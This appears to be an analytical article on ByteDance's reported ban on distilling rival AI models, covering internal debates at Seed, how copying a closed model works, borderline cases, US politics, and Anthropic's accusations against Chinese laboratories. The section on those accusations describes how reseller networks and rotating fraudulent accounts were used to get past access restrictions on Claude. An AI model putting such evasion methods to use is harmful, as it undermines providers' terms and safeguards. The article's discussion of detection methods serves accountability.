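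In both accounts, ByteDance first used GPT's output and later prohibited its use. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the policy predates the threat of American sanctions. That is true of the rule on GPT, but ByteDance already had a practical reason for it in 2023, since the company could lose its access by breaking OpenAI's terms. The early rule is therefore weak evidence that Zhang already objected to distillation on principle.

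It didn't settle the matter either. Luo reports at least three major debates inside Seed from 2025 on, each when competitors seemed to be pulling ahead.

After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, some researchers felt that Seed had people and chips comparable to DeepSeek's but no model that reasoned as well as R1. Many in the industry suspected, without proof, that DeepSeek had trained on American models' output. The researchers proposed adding answers from leading closed American models to Seed's training, while keeping its own pre-training. ByteDance rejected the idea.

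The question of distillation came up again around the end of 2025, as American laboratories installed large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. ByteDance had trained its video model Seedance 2.0 largely on H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. Supporters of distillation argued that Seed could learn from a frontier model's answers which approaches already worked, without spending scarce chips testing them all. The idea gained support in the laboratory, but top management again withheld approval.

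Kimi K3 set off the most intense debate. Moonshot is much smaller than ByteDance, yet K3 was in the same broad range as leading closed American models. This time some researchers suggested distilling only open-weight models as a compromise, but Zhang refused that too. ByteDance could have run these models on its own servers, without opening false accounts, and some licences would have reduced the legal risk.

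ByteDance employees told The Information that the refusal to distil was one reason the company's language models trailed those of other Chinese laboratories, according to DoNews. In December, Zhu said Seed had made the decision after internal discussion. According to Luo, management repeatedly turned down researchers' requests to distil. If Luo is right, some of the researchers bound by the rule think it is a mistake, which gives them a reason to look for exceptions.

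### How copying a closed model works

When a developer can see all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, it can train the student to match them. The loss for one position in the text is then

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives one token 70%, another 20% and a third 10%, the student learns from a single example that all three are possible and how likely each is.

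A closed model usually returns only finished text, so the student trains on that text as it would on any other. Its loss at each position is −log p(student) for the token the teacher produced. If the teacher answers the same question many times, it will produce the first token about 70% of the time, and the student's average loss will approach the formula above. Copying a closed model therefore works on the same principle but needs more examples.

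Zhang Chi, the former Seed researcher, explained in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that training on answers from rivals' models is faster and cheaper than paying experts to write them. Instead of paying an expert for a long, correct explanation of a mathematics problem, a company can ask Gemini, Claude or GPT and copy the answer into its training data. These models usually get the answer right if the problem is not too hard.

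A company can train on its own synthetic data in the same way, but the abilities have to come from its own model. Suppose Seed's model solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of 20. Seed can generate 100 attempts, run them, and train on the five or so that work. If the model never solves the problem, Seed has no working solutions to train on. A rival's model that succeeds half the time would supply about 50 from the same number of attempts. Distillation therefore helps most where a company's own model fails, which for Seed includes much of coding.

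### Hard cases

The reported policy clearly forbids training on Kimi K3's answers, but it is less clear whether it forbids using a rival's parameters. The paper on Cola2, ByteDance's experimental text generator, came out three months after Zhang's talk. Cola2's decoder started from the parameters of an Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B-Base. This is not distillation in the usual sense, because it does not require the Alibaba model to answer any questions. But Cola2 inherited the results of Alibaba's training more directly than a model trained on the Alibaba model's answers would. Cola2 is a research project and some of the work may predate the meeting, so it is weak evidence about Seed's products.

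The public web now contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and developers cannot reliably filter it out. If only 2% of a 50-trillion-token data set came from such models, that would be a trillion tokens. As Luo describes it, the policy is about deliberately training on a rival's output, so text picked up accidentally from the web would not break it. Data from outside suppliers is a harder case, because a supplier's staff might ask Claude to write what they are supposed to write themselves. If ByteDance knew this and bought the data anyway, it would be distilling Claude indirectly.

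In reinforcement learning, Seed could use a rival's model to score its own model's answers. Seed's model would never train on the rival's text, but over millions of answers it would learn to write answers that the rival's model scores highly. Anthropic treats this as distillation. Accounts of ByteDance's policy don't mention it, but a score is also a model's output, so a strict reading of Zhang's words would forbid it. Using a rival's model only to test a finished model seems more acceptable. However, if Seed repeatedly chose between versions of its model by Claude's scores, those scores would still gradually influence the model.

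Zhang Chi said that ByteDance's international divisions could use Cursor, a programming tool that runs on models including Claude. If Claude wrote some of ByteDance's code and Seed trains on that code, Seed's model learns from Claude even though ByteDance owns the code.

**Published research.** Taking an idea from a paper is not distillation, because the developer still has to build and train the model itself. Seed could therefore adopt Kimi K3's published methods for balancing experts, or an American laboratory's training recipe, without breaking the rule. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu said that Hyper-Connections, Seed's own 2024 design for passing information between layers along several parallel paths, had inspired a similar one at DeepSeek.

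### The technical arguments

Zhang mainly argues that imitation can approach the original but hardly surpass it. That limit matters most to a company already close to the leader. Seed is well behind, so it could improve a great deal before reaching it. The researchers who wanted to distil meant to supplement Seed's own training, not replace it. They could have distilled first and then improved the model further through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which doesn't require a teacher model.

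Zhu objects that copying would stop Seed from learning how to do this work itself. He said that if a team adds a lot of high-quality distilled data in post-training, it can no longer tell how good its pre-training was. For example, two base models might score 45% and 55% on a coding test, but both reach 80% after training on distilled data. The team might then choose the worse recipe for its next, much larger model, which would be an expensive mistake on a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

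Seed could avoid part of this problem by testing each base model before adding the distilled data, or by giving a copy ordinary post-training for comparison. Either would take far less compute than another pre-training run. But Zhu also said that a team can't learn how to construct such data itself if it doesn't know how its rival did so. This is his strongest point, because Seed needs enormous amounts of synthetic data for a larger model and will have to make much of it itself.

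He also expects distillation to become less useful. Models may do more of their reasoning internally, in numbers that people cannot read, which would leave rivals less written reasoning to copy. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses an architecture similar to Seed's Ouro, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If those reports are right, the change may already have begun. But customers will still need readable answers and working code, and a rival can train on those. A company that expects written reasoning to disappear soon could also decide to copy as much as possible now.

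钛媒体 offers another argument, based on research by Oxford and Meta. Models that train too heavily on synthetic data can "collapse", permanently losing rare patterns. A company's own synthetic data can cause this too, so the argument supports caution with all synthetic data but doesn't favor Seed's over Claude's.

### Law, politics and TikTok

Distilling American models could also expose ByteDance to US penalties. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. But in July, according to Stan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

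ByteDance has more to lose from this than most of its rivals because of TikTok. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) says both of The Information's sources attributed the decision to the risk of renewed attention from Washington. Hess's headline, *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (2026), gives the same explanation.

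Luo's sources said the opposite, that TikTok's future carried "almost zero" weight. According to 钛媒体, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, also denied on 6 August that the company insisted on developing its own technology because of outside pressure. He said he wanted the team to build a solid technical foundation. His denial is weak evidence, because he would have had good reason to make it whether or not it was true. It is also compatible with outside pressure being one of several reasons, and The Information had called TikTok only "one reason".

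Zhang's refusal to allow the distillation of open-weight models is better evidence. If he had only wanted to avoid trouble with Anthropic or Washington, he could have accepted that compromise. It still carried some risk, though, because American officials say Moonshot improperly used Anthropic's technology to train Kimi K3. If they are right, a Seed model distilled from K3 would have learned partly from Claude, and ByteDance could have faced the same accusation. So politics was probably part of the reason, but it doesn't fully explain such a broad ban.

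### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It then accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June, which Reuters described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Accused company | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
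|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 February | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | 23 February | more than 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | 23 February | more than 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 10 June | more than 28.8 million | – |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies used resellers, which spread requests over thousands of accounts so that new ones could replace any that Anthropic closed. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

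Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Its post gave totals and described the methods but did not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported controls on chip exports to China, and it said distillation undermines those controls.

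Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but complained that the Chinese companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

The largest of these campaigns would have produced little text by pre-training standards. If each of Alibaba's reported exchanges yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would be 144 billion, or 0.3% of a 50-trillion-token run. That could make a difference in post-training, but it wouldn't supply the data a 10-trillion-parameter model needs. One trillion tokens would take 200 million exchanges, about seven times Alibaba's reported number. A company could generate that much text far more easily with an open-weight model on its own servers, so Zhang's refusal of the compromise hurts Seed more than the ban on closed models does.

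Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that Anthropic had also taken its complaint to White House officials. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, publicly accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's latest model to train Kimi K3. If he meant Fable 5, which came out in June, Moonshot could have used that model's answers only late in K3's training. China disputes the claims about K3 and has responded with its own accusations, according to The Next Web.

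### Why Anthropic did not accuse ByteDance

Pekingnology also lists Z.ai (Zhipu) among the companies Anthropic has accused. ByteDance was not among them by early August, as Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) also noted. 钛媒体 suggests this may be because ByteDance avoided distillation or because its language models were too weak to worry Anthropic.

Anthropic's description of its methods is some evidence against the second explanation. Anthropic looked for suspicious traffic, which doesn't depend on how good the resulting model is, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model. It also named DeepSeek, which accounted for about 1% of the exchanges in the February total. If ByteDance had run a campaign like Alibaba's, Anthropic would probably have noticed and would have had little reason not to say so.

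But a company can distil without leaving any trace in Anthropic's records, by using GPT or Gemini, buying the answers from a supplier, or running an open-weight model on its own servers. The lack of an accusation is therefore fairly good evidence that ByteDance did not copy Claude on a large scale through fraudulent accounts, but very little evidence about whether it distilled in other ways.

One remark by Zhang Chi seems to suggest the opposite. Comparing Chinese companies' data with that of their American competitors, he said that "we sort of spent too much time on distillation" and perhaps had the best technique for it. The comparison suggests he meant Chinese laboratories in general, though he may have meant ByteDance, where he had worked until early 2026. His work there, at Seed, was on mathematics, not on the main language model.

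### How anyone could tell

ByteDance has started using technical checks to trace suspected distillation, according to Luo, but has not published any results. Outsiders could compare a Seed model's answers with those of Claude or Kimi K3 and look for the same unusual phrases and mistakes. A close match would be suspicious but not conclusive, since both models may have learned from the same web pages. A developer can also rewrite the answers before training on them, so a poor match wouldn't clear ByteDance.

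Anthropic or another closed developer could give suspicious accounts an invented fact that appears nowhere else. If a Seed model later repeated it, ByteDance would have trouble explaining why. This test could expose a breach but not prove compliance, because a model that never repeated the fact might have learned from a different rival.

To show that it follows the rule, ByteDance would have to let an independent auditor inspect the sources of its training data and its records of requests to other companies' models. It could also publish test results for the base model before post-training, so outsiders could see how much of the final performance came from its own pre-training. Even publishing the parameters would not be enough, since anyone can download Kimi K3's parameters and people still disagree about whether Moonshot copied Claude.

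In 2023, leaked documents revealed ByteDance's use of GPT. Zhang addressed about 2,000 Seed researchers at the July meeting, according to 钛媒体. It would be hard to keep systematic distillation secret in a laboratory of that size, especially after such long internal arguments, so a breach of the instruction might well leak too.
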